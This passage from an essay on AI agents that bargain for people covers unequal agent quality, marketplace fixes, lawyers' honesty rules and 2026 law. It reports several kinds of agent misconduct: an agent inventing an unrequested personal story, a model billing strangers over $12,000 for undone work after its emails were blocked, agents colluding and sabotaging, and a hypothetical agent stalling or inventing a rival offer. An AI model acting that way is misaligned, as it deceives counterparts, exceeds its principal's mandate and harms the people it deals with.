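One reply to the argument is that agents will help most where people now bargain badly or not at all. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now serve mainly the wealthy. An agent could give other people some of the same help, such as comparing prices, challenging unfair charges and managing subscriptions. Economists also expect agents to make searching and bargaining much cheaper, although Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that the results for users depend on how capable the agent is.

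A car dealership negotiates every day, while most customers do so only occasionally, as Zach Shefska observes in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026). His company, CarEdge, sells automated car-buying help, so he has an interest in saying this, but the difference in experience is obvious. Even a mediocre agent that collects written quotes from ten dealers may do better than a customer who visits one. In Project Deal, 46 percent of participants who were asked said they would pay for such an agent, so they seem to have valued it even if some had the weaker model.

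This reply holds only if a weak agent is better than none. A buyer whose agent reveals her budget would have done better to accept the list price. People without an agent may also gain when others use good ones, as may have happened to players who never delegated in the chip-trading experiment. The reply is therefore strongest for tasks that people now skip because they take too long, since even a small gain is more than they would otherwise get.

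Another proposal is to provide everyone with a baseline agent, much as some countries provide a basic bank account or a public defender. This would mainly prevent the worst errors, such as overspending or revealing the user's budget. People who pay for a better agent would still have an advantage, and the provider would have to keep upgrading the baseline one.

A common baseline could also spare people a costly race to buy better agents. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use Haiku, and each can upgrade to Opus for $1 per deal. By Project Deal's estimates, upgrading earns the seller an extra $2.68 or saves the buyer $2.45, whatever the other side does, so both have a reason to pay for it. But if both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents. After paying for the upgrade, the seller is 77 cents worse off than if both had kept Haiku, and the buyer is $1.23 worse off, unless the better agents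 also find better trades. Both would therefore prefer that neither upgrade, but if they agreed to keep Haiku, each would have a reason to break the agreement.

A marketplace could instead match agents by ability, as chess tournaments often do with players. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both were Opus, though the items differed. Matching would prevent the most uneven negotiations. But it would sometimes block a sale that both people want, for example when a buyer finds the right bicycle but its owner has a better agent. Users could also get around the rule by having a strong agent negotiate badly until its rating fell. And a merchant with a large, capable model has no reason to join a market that removes that advantage.

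Marketplaces could get many of the same benefits by running every agent on the same model, as the real version of Project Deal did. The operator would then need rules against using what it learns from one side to help the other. For standard goods, a posted price or a strategyproof auction may be simpler, because an agent that is better at guessing what others will do has little or no advantage.

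### What an agent may do with what it knows

Suppose the seller's agent works out from the student's messages that he starts a new job on Monday and needs the bicycle to get there. The agent could offer a Saturday handover for a few dollars more, which suits both sides. It could also stall until Sunday evening, when he has no time to find another bicycle, and demand $75. Or it could invent another buyer who has offered $72. The counterpart model is equally accurate in all three cases, and a more accurate model would make each tactic work better. Any limit on the agent's conduct therefore has to cover how it uses what it knows.

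Agents sometimes write falsehoods that nobody asked for. When two agents in Project Deal arranged a free day with an employee's dog, one blamed its slow reply on having just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The story did no harm, but an agent with the same habit could invent a service history for a used car. The seller might then face a complaint about a claim she never made or saw.

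An instruction that mentions only profit can make this worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices, and none of the seven models earned anything. The experiment involved no bargaining, but it illustrates the risk when a principal gives an agent a target without limits.

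People exploit agents too. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That was an older model, and the employees did it for fun. But a buyer who finds such a weakness can use it in every negotiation with the same model, whereas a trick that works on one human shopkeeper may fail with the next.

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. If sellers' agents colluded on price, every buyer would pay more, even if each agent was loyal to its principal.

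Harsh or dishonest tactics gained agents little in Project Swap and in Pan and colleagues' negotiations, although the tournament entry that tricked other agents into revealing their limits did gain by doing so. So users probably lose little in ordinary bargaining if a provider stops its agents from lying, but the provider also has to protect its users from agents that use such tricks.

### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

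In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to Colliander, who summarises the report, two people familiar with the talks said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The talks covered haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and negotiating a better salary. Anthropic declined to comment.

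One idea was to have the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's mandate and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". More suspicion makes an agent harder to cheat but also makes it turn down more honest offers.

The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers distinguish bluffing from lying. They forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to others, but the official commentary says that estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such statements. By that standard, an agent could write that $65 is the lowest price its principal would take, even if she would accept $40, but it could not invent an offer of $72 from another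 buyer. The rule wouldn't stop an agent from waiting until Sunday evening to raise the price, because that requires no false statement.

The comparison with lawyers has limits. A lawyer who lies can lose the right to practise, and a law firm generally can't represent both sides of a negotiation. An AI provider may represent both sides thousands of times a day, and Anthropic did represent both sides in every deal in its own markets. If both agents run on the same model, the provider's fairness rules apply to both customers, and a change that helps one may harm the other. The agents may also have the same blind spots, so neither would catch the other's mistake.

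Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have also compared agents with stockbrokers. American brokers have to look for the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Project Swap's figure of 61 percent shows why testing for understanding matters, since an agent could follow every rule about honesty and still get its principal a book she doesn't want to read.

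### The law in 2026

Older law covers some of the basics when AI models transact for people. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal and policy frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet", which is true of many questions about loyalty and fair dealing between agents. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The student therefore can't escape a deal just because his agent made it without asking him. Courts can also hold a company to what its software tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount fare.

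It is less clear who is responsible when an agent makes a false statement that neither its principal nor its provider intended. Manchon describes how a chain of defensible decisions can leave nobody responsible. In this case, the woman told her agent to get a good price, the provider trained a persuasive model, and the marketplace only passed on the messages. Manchon argues that someone has to be named to answer for the system. Otherwise, the student who paid too much because of an invented rival offer might have to find out which of them to blame.

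Much of the recent litigation is about whether an agent may enter the market at all. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for a user, arguing that Comet had entered the site without permission while disguised as an ordinary browser. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the agent. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that order. Manchon quotes the court's reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", because the agent acts only on the user's instructions. The court declined to rehear the appeal in September, and the lawsuit continues.

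The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. Pattison and colleagues, writing in July before the ruling, list other ways an American website can keep agents out. It can ban automated access in its terms of service and sue for breach of contract. In rarer cases it can argue that automated visits amount to trespass. In 2000 a court accepted that argument from eBay against a company whose program generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic, but later California law made such claims harder to win without proof of harm. Pattison and colleagues propose that people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only as far as necessary to prevent specific harms.

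Competition law also limits the data a counterpart model may learn from. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, and treated it as a party to coordination among them. A settlement proposed in November 2025, which Manchon describes, would bar RealPage from feeding its models competitors' current private data or training them on active leases. A landlord could still use other data to estimate what a tenant would pay.

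Sellers may still treat a customer differently because she has sent an agent. In Kern's interview, Shefska accepts that a dealer may check whether an agent is authorised, but argues that the dealer should need a compelling reason to withhold a written price it would give a human shopper. He expects agents to identify themselves openly, and mentions a protocol that the companies Sierra and Meta have announced for doing so. Pattison and colleagues also want agents to declare their purpose and whom they act for. Both proposals would help honest sellers recognise real customers, but a seller who knew that weak models overpay could charge more whenever it recognised one. An agent would therefore be safer proving its authority without disclosing its model.
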